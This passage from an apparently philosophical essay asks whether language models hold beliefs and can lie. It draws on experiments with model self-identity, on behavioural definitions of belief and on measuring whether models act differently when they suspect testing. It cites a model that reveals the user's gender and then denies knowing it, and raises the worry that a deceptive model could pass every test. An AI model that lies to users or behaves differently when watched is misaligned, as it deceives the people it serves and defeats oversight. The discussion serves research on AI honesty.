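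Smith and colleagues don't share this view, but their experiments give it some support. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this so firmly that they think the instruction changed its belief about what it was. When they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, it gave up the role much more easily. Rewording a question doesn't change Ana's belief about the gearbox. If one word can determine whether a model believes something or only pretends to, there may be no settled belief for its statements to contradict.

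They also imagine a program that is only an enormous table storing an answer to every possible question. Some of its answers might look exactly like strategic deception, but no probe could find anything in the table that distinguished the lies from the other answers.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless defend attributing beliefs to language models. Like Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. For example, a programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" she is using a different tool, and corrects it, usually gets better results. Liang and colleagues similarly write of a model's "effective belief". Ren and colleagues add that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions, which makes it more useful to describe them as having beliefs.

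Researchers can apply a behavioural definition without first settling what a mind is. But the definition can't always identify a single belief, because different beliefs may predict the same behaviour. Often this is harmless. If you say you left your keycard at home, it rarely matters whether you believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. But it would matter a great deal whether a model is honest or is waiting for a chance to deceive, and the two might behave identically in every test anyone has thought of.

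One could also avoid mental terms altogether. Smith and colleagues suggest measuring whether a model produces false statements, or whether it behaves differently when it has more reason to think someone is testing it. These measurements could reveal dangerous behaviour without any theory of belief. But they couldn't distinguish lies from mistakes, and Smith and colleagues note that the result would not strictly be a deception detector.

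They expect better evidence from models that act as well as talk, since these have more opportunities to contradict their words by their actions. A simple case is the model that writes *allée* and then denies knowing the user's gender. If belief is defined by behaviour, this denial is a lie in van Ditmarsch's sense. For it to be a lie under BIC, the model must also intend the user to believe it. In its chain of thought, the model writes only that it should deny knowing, as it was trained to write, so it may have learned to keep the secret without wanting anyone to believe anything.
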